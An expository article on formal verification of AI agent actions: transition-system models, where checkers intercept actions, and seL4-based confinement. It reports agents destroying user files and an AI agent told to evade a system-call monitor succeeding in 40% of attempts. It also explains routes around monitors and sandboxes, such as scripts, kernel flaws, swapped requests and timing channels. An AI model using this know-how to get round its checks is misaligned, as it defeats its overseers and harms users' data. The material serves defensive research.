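# Formal models of software, operating-system and network environments for checking agent actions

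## What it means to check an agent's action against a model

An AI agent is an AI model and the program around it, which together carry out a task by issuing actions to a computer. An action is one thing the agent asks a system to do, such as run a command, call a tool, send a network request or click a button. A coding agent may issue hundreds of actions in a session, usually with all the permissions of the person who started it, and some of those actions do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% described an irreversible total or partial loss. Such losses are the reason to check an action before it runs.

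One way to check an agent's action is by calculation. Much of what a computer's software does follows rules that people wrote down, so an engineer can describe the relevant part of the machine in mathematics or logic, precisely enough for a program to compute what an action could do. This description is called a formal model. The engineer then states in the same language what must never happen, and a checking program works out whether the proposed action could cause it.

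### States, transitions and rules

A formal model is usually a transition system. A state describes everything the model represents at one moment; for a file system, that might be which files exist, where they are and what they contain. A transition is a triple (s, a, s′), meaning that action a, taken in state s, can lead to state s′. T is the set of all transitions in the model. An action may have several possible next states. For example, a deletion can finish, stop halfway because the program crashed, or fail for lack of permission, and a careful model has a transition for each outcome.

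A safety rule is a precise statement of what must never happen, written over states and actions. Write R(s, a, s′) when the step from s to s′ by action a respects the rule. The check on a proposed action a in the current state s is then:

> for every s′ such that (s, a, s′) is in T, R(s, a, s′) holds.

The checker allows the action if the condition holds and refuses it if even one next state breaks the rule. But if the engineer never described some command, T contains no transition for it. There are then no next states to check, so the condition is trivially true and the unknown command passes. A checker therefore has to refuse any action that its model does not cover.

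Checking one action at a time can still protect a whole session. For example, if a rule about states alone, such as "the backup directory exists", holds at the start and each action passes the check, then by induction the rule holds after every action. This works only if T also accounts for what other programs on the machine do in the meantime.

Some rules concern the order of events, which a snapshot of the machine's current state does not record. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline agent that may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger has flown none of the flights in it. They keep a log of earlier tool calls alongside the other data, which makes the history part of the state, so the rule about order can be written as an ordinary condition on that state.

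Every safety rule forbids something that happens at a definite step, so an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. Computer scientists call a requirement such as "the agent eventually finishes its task" a liveness property, and no single step can break it.

### One deletion, two models

Ana keeps her personal files under /home/ana, and her safety rule is that no action may delete anything there. An agent with Ana's permissions is building a website in /srv/shop. To clear out old output, it proposes to delete everything in "build/".

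The first model is a minimal model of a file system, in which a state is a list of full pathnames, each marked as a file or a directory. Since "build/" does not begin with a slash, the model puts the working directory in front of it and gets /srv/shop/build/. The action removes every pathname that begins with /srv/shop/build/ and no others. The rule holds if every pathname that began with /home/ana/ before the action is still on the list afterwards. No pathname can begin with both /srv/shop/build/ and /home/ana/, so the action passes. This argument does not depend on which files are on the disk, so it proves that the rule holds for every state the model can describe.

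Now suppose that build is a symbolic link, a special file that contains the path of another location, in this case /home/ana. The first model can't represent this link. A program that fills in the model's state by listing build/ will get Ana's own files and record her thesis.tex, for example, as /srv/shop/build/thesis.tex, with no sign that anything is wrong.

The second model adds links as a third kind of entry and replaces the prefix comparison with Linux's actual lookup procedure, which is described in the manual page *path_resolution(7)*. The kernel, the core of the operating system, starts at the root directory if the name begins with a slash and at the working directory otherwise. It then takes the parts of the name in order. If a part is a directory, the kernel continues inside it. If a part is a symbolic link, the kernel resolves the link and continues from where it leads. For build/thesis.tex,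 the kernel starts in /srv/shop, finds that build is a link, moves to /home/ana and finds thesis.tex there. Deleting it would leave one of Ana's files missing in the next state, which breaks the rule, so the checker refuses the action.

Neither check made an error of logic. The first gave the right answer for a machine without links, and Ana's machine has one.

The exact wording of the command matters too. According to the Linux manual's *symlink(7)* page, nearly every system call follows links in the leading part of a pathname, but the call that removes a file does not follow a link in the last position. So `rm -r build/*`, which the shell expands to build/thesis.tex and its neighbours, deletes Ana's files, while `rm -r build` removes only the link.

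The first model's mistake has also occurred in shipped software. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59829 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions of the coding agent Claude Code below 1.0.120 ignored symbolic links when checking a user's deny rules, so the agent could reach a forbidden file through a link. The flaw had a low severity score. Zhong and colleagues describe a worse outcome from a different omission. An agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the shell reads an unescaped "~" as the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory. Predicting this requires a model of the shell as well as the disk.

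The second model also has gaps. Linux can mount one directory at the location of another, so build could lead to /home/ana without a link, and a model that leaves out mounts would again allow the deletion. Ana's rule may be at fault too. As written, it allows an agent to overwrite thesis.tex with nothing, because the pathname stays in place. This gap is serious because harmful writes, including those that cut files to zero bytes, made up 44% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, compared with 39% for deletions.

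Even with a good model and a good rule, a checker can wrongly pass an action if it starts from the wrong state. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) makes this point about robots, whose programs can act unsafely when the observed state is wrong, even if engineers have verified them against a correct specification. The same problem occurs on a disk if another program replaces the directory `build` with a link just after the checker has looked at it.

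### Sound checks and complete checks

A check is sound if it never passes an action that could break the rule in the model, and complete if it passes every action that cannot break it. Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that refuses everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete.

Both definitions refer to the model. The check on the first model was sound in that sense, but it would not have saved Ana's thesis. For a pass to carry over to the real machine, the model has to be an over-approximation, meaning that T contains every step the real machine can take and possibly some that it cannot. If every step in T respects the rule, so does every step the real machine can take. The first model fails this condition because the real machine can lose thesis.tex in one step and T has no such step.

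The surplus steps have a price. Imagine a third, cruder model in which deleting any pathname that contains a link may remove anything on the disk. It spares the engineer the work of tracking where links point, and it covers whatever Linux might do with them. It also leads the checker to refuse a harmless command:

| Command, when build points to /home/ana | Effect on Linux | No links in the model | Links as Linux treats them | A link may lead anywhere |
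|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r build/*` | Deletes Ana's files | Pass | Refuse | Refuse |
| `rm -r build` | Removes only the link | Pass | Pass | Refuse |

Needless refusals are a safety problem because people switch off protection that gets in their way. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

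*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for agents built on language models. It found no approach that was sound, complete and able to scale to large problems while also preserving the meaning of the original requirement and keeping the agent useful.

### Testing, proof and monitoring

Testing means running a system on chosen cases and looking at the results. A hundred trial deletions in a hundred directories would not show how deletion handles links if none of the directories contained one. A proof covers every case the model describes, including those nobody thought to test, but nothing outside the model. Runtime monitoring checks a real execution step by step as it happens. A monitor can look up the actual state, whereas a proof must allow for every possible state, so a monitor often needs a less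 detailed model. But it can use only what has happened so far, and it may block a bad step when no good step is left.

The check defined above takes the current state from the running machine, as a monitor does, and then reasons about all the next states, as a proof does. Dantas and colleagues write the general problem as π ⊨ φ, "plan π satisfies property φ", and allow for settling it before, during or after execution, though an answer after execution is of little use if the action cannot be reversed.

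*Soteria*, the system with the airline example, uses both a proof and a monitor. The agent first writes a plan in a small formal language. One plan looks up a reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the booking is at most 24 hours old, but it doesn't check whether the passenger has already flown. Dafny, an automated proof tool, checks all paths through the plan at once, and the system rejects the plan before the agent calls any tools. The agent then repairs it.

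The monitor is there in case the agent later strays from its plan or the proof is incomplete. Before each call, it adds the proposed call to the log of completed ones and tests the rules on the actual values. After the call, it checks whether the result matches the tool's description. If it doesn't, the monitor aborts the run, because the proof relied on that description.

On 207 tasks with four AI models, He and colleagues report that no run broke a rule, while the best alternative reached 93% conformance. The monitor blocks whatever breaks a rule as the researchers formalised it, so this result is less surprising than it looks. People had to read the formal rules by hand to check that they captured the airline's policy. Task success is more informative, and it averaged 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. When a system only blocks actions, task success can be far lower. Dantas and colleagues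 cite an experiment in which a system stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, which the reviewers want to see replicated, but the contrast suggests that an agent needs a safe alternative along with the refusal.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers have checked hardware and software designs against transition systems for decades. In May 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind for AI in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In Ana's case, the world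 model is the transition system, the specification is her rule, and the verifier is the program that works through the next states. The proposal is much more ambitious than Ana's check because it is meant to give quantitative guarantees for AI systems whose effects reach far beyond a disk.

ARIA, a British public research funder, has run a programme along these lines, called Safeguarded AI, since mid-2024. It began with the control of cyber-physical systems, in which software steers physical machinery. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that its tools would also serve software and hardware verification, with a formally verified firewall as the likely first demonstration. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's restated thesis of May 2026, makes cybersecurity the initial focus and plans to move later from discrete to continuous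 states and from pure software to systems with physical dynamics. Putting software first is only weak evidence that software is easier, because the two directors also cite the urgency of cyberattacks and the faster feedback in information technology.

One reason to expect software to be easier to model than the physical world is that a file system has a finite list of names and a written procedure for looking them up, while a kitchen or a road has neither. The procedure even specifies how many symbolic links Linux will follow in one pathname, which is 40. But the Linux manual also lists a different limit for kernels before version 4.2, of 8 nested links, and a limit of 5 for still older ones. For the system call that gives a file a second name, the POSIX standard of 2001 prescribed one treatment of symbolic links and Linux adopted another; the 2008 edition permits both. A real machine follows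 a very large number of such rules, in particular versions, while many programs change its state at once. Ammann concedes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and is betting that AI tools will change this. The question is whether exact rules make a world model easier to obtain for software than for the physical world, and whether they make it easy enough that a passed check can be trusted on the machine where the action will run.

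## Choosing where actions are intercepted

A checker can judge only the actions that reach it, and the form in which they arrive limits what it can work out about them. Ana's agent could empty `build` by calling a file tool, issuing a shell command or running a Python script it had written earlier. The boundary is the interface at which the checker intercepts actions. It determines which of these routes the checker covers and which part of the machine the formal model has to describe.

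### The reference monitor

Security engineers worked out what such a checker needs long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer when any of them might write a program to get at the others' data. The study recommends a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

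A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, and the system must invoke it on every access. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they cannot know that it works in all cases.

Anderson's example of a failure is GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it did not always invoke this check, because it suspended it while the operating system did work on the program's behalf, such as input and output. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

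### Five possible boundaries

Suppose the agent writes a script, `clean.py`, that deletes everything in `build` and posts a summary to a web server. The checker receives something different at each boundary:

| Boundary | What reaches the checker when the agent runs the script |
|---|---|
| Typed tool call | `run_command(command="python clean.py")` |
| Shell command | `python clean.py` |
| HTTP request | A request that carries the summary, and no trace of the deletion |
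| System call | `unlink("build/thesis.tex")`, a similar call for each other file, then a connection to an IP address |
| Kernel capability | A request that is valid only if the process holds a token for the object concerned |

A typed tool call names an operation and gives each argument a declared type. It is the closest of the five to the user's terms, so a checker can apply the airline's cancellation rule without modelling disks or networks. But the checker receives only what the agent declares. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anderson's second requirement becomes an assumption about the deployment at this level, because the checker cannot monitor a script that the agent writes and runs. *AgentKernel* (2026) adds that a malicious tool whose arguments pass inspection can still start other programs or use resources outside its declared scope.

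Intercepting shell commands covers more actions, since one line can start any program on the machine, but the text of a command doesn't determine its effect. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads `scratch/report.txt` to a website, copies a company's confidential inventory over that file, and issues the same upload command again. Only the second upload leaks the inventory. The text shows even less of the effect when the command runs a script. Sistla and colleagues also tested Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a second AI model reviews commands before they run, and it did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

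For HTTP requests, the checker is a proxy between the agent and the network. It receives the address, headers and body that the remote service will act on. Some systems also check browser agents at this point. The proxy cannot detect local damage or traffic that bypasses it. Encryption hides the contents of requests unless the proxy can decrypt them.

Programs open files, delete them and connect to servers through system calls to the kernel, whether the request comes from a tool, a shell command or a script. For this reason, *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules inside the kernel, with 1.9% to 8.4% overhead.

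A system call lacks context. The call that opens a connection gives an IP address but no URL. If an agent searches a directory tree with `grep -r`, the trace shows it opening every file there, including secret ones that had nothing to do with the search. Tether, the monitor that Sistla and colleagues built, has to treat them all as read by the agent, and it blocks later actions on that basis. This caused 17 of its 74 false alarms on 1,590 harmless runs. *ClawLess* (2026) translates a formal policy into rules on system calls and has a related difficulty, because the same call may need different permissions depending on its arguments.

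Tracing system calls also misses some activity. Linux's io_uring interface and shared memory let programs move data without the usual read and write calls, so Tether blocks both. A database server that is already running executes queries in its own process, where Tether doesn't trace them. Early versions of Tether missed hard links, which give a file a second name. An AI agent told to get past the monitor succeeded in 40% of attempts at first and in none after two rounds of repairs.

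A check can intercept actions at a low level without being formal. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls before the kernel executes them, but it uses a language model to decide the calls that its preset rules don't settle.

The fifth boundary relies on possession of capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named in it. On a kernel that uses capabilities, a process without one for /home/ana cannot make a valid request to delete anything there. However, the kernel does not check how a holder uses its rights, so an agent with a capability to write to thesis.tex can empty the file. An agent that lacks a capability may also get a program that holds it to act on the agent's behalf.

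*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as a semantic gap, where people express a policy at one level of abstraction and have to enforce it at another. Conventional systems enforce policies in layers. The kernel controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. Agents lack such layers and turn broad instructions directly into low-level actions.

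Because of this gap, intercepting every action doesn't settle which ones to allow. Hempel and colleagues run the whole agent in a small virtual machine and put the monitor outside it, on the file and network channels. They assume that no other channels lead out, that the AI provider doesn't collude with the attacker, and that the host and monitor work correctly. Under these assumptions, every outside effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. The setup adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per request. A policy decides whether to release most effects, and a language model or a person decides the rest. For those decisions, Hempel and colleagues offer measurements but no guarantee.

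### Containment verification

The main advantage of the typed boundary is that the software behind it can be small enough to verify. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified an agent framework, the ordinary program that receives an AI model's output and carries out the actions in it. They represent the AI as a procedure with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. Dafny, the proof tool that also checks plans in *Soteria*, can assume nothing about such a procedure beyond its return type, so a proof must hold for every action the procedure could return, in every order. This treatment is called havoc semantics.

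Each step now also produces an event, which records what the framework does to the outside world. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The safety rule becomes a condition P(s, a, e, s′) on the old state, the action, the event and the new state.

There are two transition systems with the same set of actions. One is a short specification, with states m and rule P_M. The other is a detailed model of the framework, with states c and rule P_C. Two relations connect them: Sim(m, c) links states and Match(e, f) links events. The framework refines the specification if three conditions hold:

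1. The initial states satisfy Sim(m₀, c₀).
2. Whenever Sim(m, c) holds and the framework can go from c to c′ on action a with event f, the specification can go from m to some m′ on the same action a with some event e, such that Sim(m′, c′) and Match(e, f) hold.
3. For each such pair of steps, P_M(m, a, e, m′) implies P_C(c, a, f, c′).

By the soundness theorem, if every step of the specification satisfies P_M for any sequence of actions, and the framework refines the specification, then every step of the framework satisfies P_C, regardless of what chooses the actions.

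The proof is by induction along any run of the framework. Condition 1 gives the specification a matching starting state, and condition 2 extends the match one step at a time, using exactly the actions that the AI chose. This produces a run of the specification, so by the first premise all its steps obey P_M. By condition 3, the steps of the framework's run obey P_M too.

The proof does not depend on how the AI was trained or what its goals are. It covers all sequences of actions, including cleverer ones that a more capable model may choose.

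Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework in which a developer builds an agent as a graph of steps. An automatic pipeline of language models wrote the specification and proof, and Dafny checked them. The interface has four kinds of action. The rule allows the agent to read only paths under a workspace directory, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a fixed number of steps. The lemma `RefinementInit` establishes condition 1, and `RefinementNext` shows that each step of the framework corresponds to a step of the specification. A final lemma combines these results with the safety of the specification and applies them to whole runs. Dafny then compiles the verified code to Python.

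The trusted base includes the rule, the translation of states and events between the two systems, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the AI's raw output into a typed action, but not the AI itself. The model leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults.

The file rule shows why a rule's wording belongs on this list. In the final lemma, the rule requires each recorded path to start with the name of the workspace directory, which is the same prefix comparison used in the first model of Ana's disk. A path through a link inside the workspace to /home/ana meets this requirement, so the theorem alone would not keep the agent out of her files.

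### Whether every effect passes through the interface

The theorem applies to the outside world only if we also assume that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears as an event in the model. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. It is the same as Anderson's second requirement, and nobody has proved it in this setting.

A tool can easily do things that the model doesn't record. For example, when the agent calls an approved tool named `format_code`, the model records a permitted call. But the tool is ordinary Python code, so it could also delete files or open a network connection, and no event would represent that. Moon and Varshney exclude direct Python calls and unmediated file or network access from their guarantee, and recommend running the framework inside a sandbox.

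The sandbox then has to enforce exclusivity, and theirs is not verified. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let a program gain extra privileges. The possibility of such flaws weakens their claim that the guarantee does not depend on the AI's capability. The theorem itself does not depend on it, but a more capable agent is more likely to find a flaw in the sandbox, and the theorem does not apply to what the agent does by exploiting that flaw.

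A tool that runs shell commands is hard to check even if the sandbox is perfect. It has a type such as `RunShell(command: string)`, and under havoc semantics the string can be anything. The framework can prove that it passes on only approved strings, but the type doesn't show what a string does. The framework must therefore either refuse nearly all strings or have a model of the shell. Moon and Varshney concede that a general shell tool "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". Their proof is strong for an agent with four narrow actions, but a coding agent is much less useful without a shell.

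### Typed calls that carry more information

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) makes tool declarations more informative by having each tool declare its effects. Each effect needs permission from both the user and the application. A compiled core, with functions proved in the proof assistant Lean, checks every call before Python code runs the tool.

The paper's main example is an agent that is allowed to send Alice the public part of a private report once. The agent works with references to stored values, so it cannot describe one document and send another. Before a message goes out, the core checks that the text came from the redaction tool, that the recipient matches the address returned by a designated directory lookup, and that the one permitted send is unused. The core marks the send as used before the mail tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails, since it may be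 unclear whether the message was sent.

Limits of this kind make permissions hard to revise. Suppose the agent has two permissions, checked in order: delete B once, and delete A once. It can delete A and then B. If the first permission is widened to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. Widening the permission has blocked a legitimate task, and it also allows the agent to delete A twice.

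Shivakumar and colleagues detect such losses with a step simulation between the old and new permission counters. On 51 revisions they wrote themselves, the check certified all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. A revision that preserves every workflow can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sends to two breaks no workflow but permits a second message.

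The application must still correctly declare what each tool does, label the sources of data, name the lookup to trust and issue approvals. When the researchers registered a batch tool without declaring all its effects, the core allowed an undeclared deletion. The redaction tool's output counts as public because the application labels it public, even if it still contains secrets. The trusted base also includes the Python code that translates the policy and calls the tools. That code gives no protection against arbitrary Python code running in the same process.

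Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies similar ideas to skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Each skill declares the kinds of effect it needs, such as network access or reading files, and Metere aims to prove that it never goes beyond them. A static analyser reads the scripts and over-approximates their effects. The AI's behaviour is unpredictable, so a type check rejects any tool call outside the declared set. An SMT solver then looks for violations in short sequences of calls. With ten kinds of effect and eight calls, there are about 210 million sequences to cover. The method assumes that the runtime can intercept every tool call. If a script assembles its commands as it runs, a sound analyser may have to treat it as capable of any effect.

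*Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*, by Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, describes Bastion, a 2024 project in which the agent would write small programs in a typed language instead of shell commands. A policy would give the agent a library of operations, such as one that writes files only in listed directories, and a verified type checker would reject any program that uses anything else. The document is a proposal for a talk, written when the project had just started and the proofs were still to come.

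### Matching the boundary to the rule

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes enforcement methods by the operations they observe, the context they have and the effects they can prevent. Context narrows the choice first, because a rule can only be checked where the information it depends on is available. The cancellation rule depends on the airline's records of whether a passenger has flown, so it belongs at the tool call. Ana's rule is about files, so it fits system calls, which name files. A rule about which companies may receive data fits the HTTP request.

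The next step is to list the routes to the forbidden effect. If one of them bypasses the chosen boundary, a lower level has to block it. *AgentKernel* combines two levels in this way. It checks the tool call to work out which system calls the tool should need, and the kernel then limits the tool and every program it starts to those calls. This works only if the list is narrow, since a tool that legitimately deletes files needs the same system call as one that deletes the wrong files.

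Hempel and colleagues can apply file changes to a copy and decide later whether to keep them. But if the agent needs the answer to a request before it can continue, the monitor must decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

The choice of boundary determines which software has to be trusted. Moon and Varshney have to trust the code behind every approved tool. Sistla and colleagues don't, but they have to trust the Linux kernel, the tracer, the temporary file system, the proxy and the program that infers actions from system calls. None of the five boundaries removes the need to judge content, such as whether an edit to a permitted source file is malicious. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another needed such a judgement.

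Intercepting actions at several points adds a risk that the points will handle the same action differently. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) considers a single policy enforced in the agent's own code, in a gateway to its tools, in a web proxy and in a hook that runs before each tool call. An interception point may forward a call that the policy denied, block a call that the policy allowed, or leave no record. An operator who relies on more than one point should send the same actions through each and compare the results.

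## Confining an agent with a verified kernel

Moon and Varshney's guarantee depends on a sandbox, which the kernel enforces. The kernel controls which memory each process can reach, which process runs next and how processes exchange messages. It runs in the processor's privileged mode, so nothing protects the rest of the machine from a fault in its code. An agent that exploits a kernel bug may be able to overwrite the checker's memory or the rule, so any rule enforced above the kernel holds only if the kernel works correctly.

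*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) says mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and cites a list with about ten critical Linux exploits per year. A microkernel minimizes privileged code by running file systems, network software and device drivers outside the kernel as ordinary processes. seL4 is a microkernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines. In 2009 it became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires.

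### From specification to machine code

*seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each kernel call does but not how. For example, its scheduler picks any program that is ready to run. The executable specification replaces this choice with a search through queues ordered by priority, and the C code implements the search with pointers and linked lists.

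Refinement proofs like the one in *Containment Verification* show that each level refines the one above it. Refinement is transitive, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks every step of these proofs.

The model also includes the programs that run on the kernel. As with havoc semantics, they may make any change to the memory they can access, so the proof holds whether they are harmless, faulty or malicious.

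The last refinement step, from the executable specification to C, exposed 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16 of them.

A compiler can still translate correct C into incorrect machine code. For some processors, an automatic tool proves that the compiled kernel behaves as the C proof assumes, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

A kernel could match its specification exactly and still let one program overwrite another's memory, if the specification allowed it. Researchers therefore proved three security properties of the specification, which carry over to the code:

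- **Integrity:** a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- **Confidentiality:** a program cannot learn information without authorisation. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, first proved this for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C.
- **Availability:** a program cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources. For instance, a process that wants the kernel to create an object must supply the memory from its own share, so an agent that starts endless threads exhausts only its own memory.

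### The integrity theorem

seL4 controls access with capabilities, which it stores in protected memory so that no process can forge one. A running system may hold hundreds of thousands of them. To keep the theorem manageable, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, state it over a simpler policy. An engineer groups the system's objects into labelled components and writes the policy p as a set of triples (x, r, y), meaning that component x may have authority r over component y. The kinds of authority include Read, Write, Send, Receive and Grant, which lets a sender pass capabilities along with a message. Another kind, Everything, means complete control.

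The component that is currently running is called the subject. Two definitions are needed:

- Fits(p, s) means that p permits all the authority present in state s, and that p is well formed for the subject.
- Integrity(p, s, s′) means that p allows the subject to make every change between s and s′.

Leaving out some technical conditions that the earlier proofs establish, the result for a kernel call a by the subject is:

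> If Fits(p, s) holds and (s, a, s′) is in T, then Integrity(p, s, s′) and Fits(p, s′) hold.

A component that calls the kernel can change only what the policy allows, and the call cannot create authority that the policy forbids. Sewell and colleagues prove the second part as a separate theorem, called authority confinement. Because Fits still holds after the call, both guarantees also apply to the next call.

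In a well-formed policy, the subject cannot have Everything authority (complete control) over another component, since it could then make that component act on its behalf. If one component can send capabilities to another through a channel with the Grant right, the policy must give each complete control over the other. An agent's channel to its checker must therefore lack Grant.

The policy must also fit the system's initial state. For systems whose components never change, *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022) recommends checking the policy with a tool and using a trustworthy loader. Some seL4 configurations have a verified loader, which reads a description of which component should hold which capability and sets up the machine to match.

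The two theorems took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines of proof. The work uncovered no behaviour in seL4 that violated integrity.

### Ana's disk behind a checker

Suppose Ana's machine runs seL4 with three components: the agent, a checker and a disk driver. The agent's component contains every program the agent runs, including `clean.py`. Apart from its own memory and threads, it holds capabilities only to one shared page of memory and one message channel, on which it can send but not receive. Its policy entries are (Agent, Read, Page), (Agent, Write, Page), (Agent, Send, Channel) and (Agent, Reset, Channel). The policy includes the last entry because the holder of any capability to a channel can sometimes reset it.

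The checker can read and write the same page and receive messages from the channel. It communicates with the disk driver through another page and channel. Only the driver can access the registers that control the disk. None of the channels carries the Grant right.

To delete a file, the agent writes a request in the shared page and sends a message. The checker reads the request, passes it to the driver if the rule allows it, and writes the answer in the page. The theorem gives these limits:

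| Part of the system | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's own memory and threads | Yes |
| The shared page | Yes, at any time |
| The message channel | Yes, by sending a message or sometimes by resetting it |
| The checker's message registers and buffer | Only by delivering a message that the checker is waiting for |
| The checker's code and private memory | No |
| The driver's memory and the disk's control registers | No |
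| The capabilities of the checker and driver | No |

These limits apply to scripts as well as tool calls, because both run with the authority of the agent's component. The kernel therefore enforces much of what Moon and Varshney had to assume about effects that bypass the framework. The theorem covers memory and kernel objects but not the contents of a disk, so Ana's files are safe from direct interference only if the disk changes solely in response to commands from its driver.

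The kernel does not implement files. To the kernel, a request to delete `build/*` is only bytes in the shared page, so the checker must determine that `build` is a link to /home/ana. If the checker uses the model without links, the deletion removes Ana's thesis even though every step satisfies the integrity theorem.

The checker must also copy each request into private memory before examining it. Otherwise the agent could wait for the checker to approve one pathname and then replace it with another in the shared page. A programming error in the checker could be worse, because a malformed request might let the agent take over the checker, send commands to the driver and reach the whole disk.

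Ana can rely less on the checker by putting the website on a second disk with its own driver and giving the checker no channel to the driver of her personal disk. Then the agent could not reach /home/ana even if the checker misread a request, and this protection would not need a model of pathnames or links. But the agent also could not read any files there that she wanted it to use.

### Proving that the checker works

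The checker could also be small enough to verify. Heiser reports that automated tools look feasible for verifying components of fewer than 500 lines, given that seL4 enforces the interfaces between them. But a proof about the checker needs precise facts about the kernel calls it makes.

Such a fact usually takes the form of a Hoare triple, {P} f {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds before call f, the postcondition Q holds when f returns. For example, a checker might call `Recv` to wait for a message from the agent. The precondition might be that the checker holds a capability to receive from the channel. The postcondition might be that the checker has the message and that the call changed nothing else in its private memory.

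Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* points out that nobody had proved that seL4's abstract specification meets conditions of this kind, which the kernel's manual describes in English. The refinement proof shows that the C code follows the specification, but not that the specification matches the manual. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) reports an automated proof of a library for building programs on seL4. Sison notes that the proof of the library's main message loop had to assume such conditions for the kernel calls.

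Waiting makes these conditions harder to prove. If no message is ready, `Recv` suspends the checker until another process wakes it. The Hoare triple must cover the call that suspends the checker, the later call that wakes it, and any finite number of unrelated calls and interrupts in between. A proof must show that those unrelated events don't change the state the checker depends on.

Sison found no earlier kernel project that had done this for a call that waits on another process. The closest was CertiKOS, another verified kernel, which did it for a call that waits for input or output. By July 2026, Sison's proofs for some seL4 cases were almost complete. The limits on the agent in Ana's system are already proved, but until Sison's proofs are finished, a proof about the checker would depend partly on an unproved reading of the manual.

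### Where the kernel proofs can fail

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that the kernel proofs assume are correct, including about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, some 1,200 lines of boot code, cache handling, and the hardware.

The kernel's proof assumes that Ana's disk controller won't overwrite the kernel. Disk controllers often bypass the processor's memory protection and copy data straight into memory, at addresses the driver sets. A faulty driver could break the assumption, so the driver has to be verified too. Hardware called an IOMMU can restrict where a device writes, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified configurations models it.

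Experience with seL4 supports its proofs and shows why their assumptions matter. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that no functional correctness defects have been found in verified code since 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of deployment. In that time, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw on some 32-bit Arm systems, where a program with certain memory capabilities could crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped. The flaw affected verified configurations because the proof assumed that cache maintenance worked. Ana's agent could not trigger it if the designer withheld the capabilities for rearranging memory, as systems built with the Microkit library do. The next major release fixed more problems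 in code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting some of them.

Software proofs also fail if the hardware doesn't behave as specified. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The program needs no capability to those rows. In the formal model, access to one page never alters another, so T contains no step for this attack. Heiser accepts that the guarantees no longer hold in such cases.

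### Timing channels

An agent can also learn a secret without reading the memory that contains it. Suppose another program accesses different parts of its memory depending on what is in Ana's thesis. These accesses change the contents of the processor's cache. The agent can then time its own memory accesses and infer from the delays what the other program did. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover this timing channel because its model of the hardware leaves out timing. Timing channels don't affect the integrity theorem, so they matter for a rule against leaking the thesis but not for Ana's rule against deleting it.

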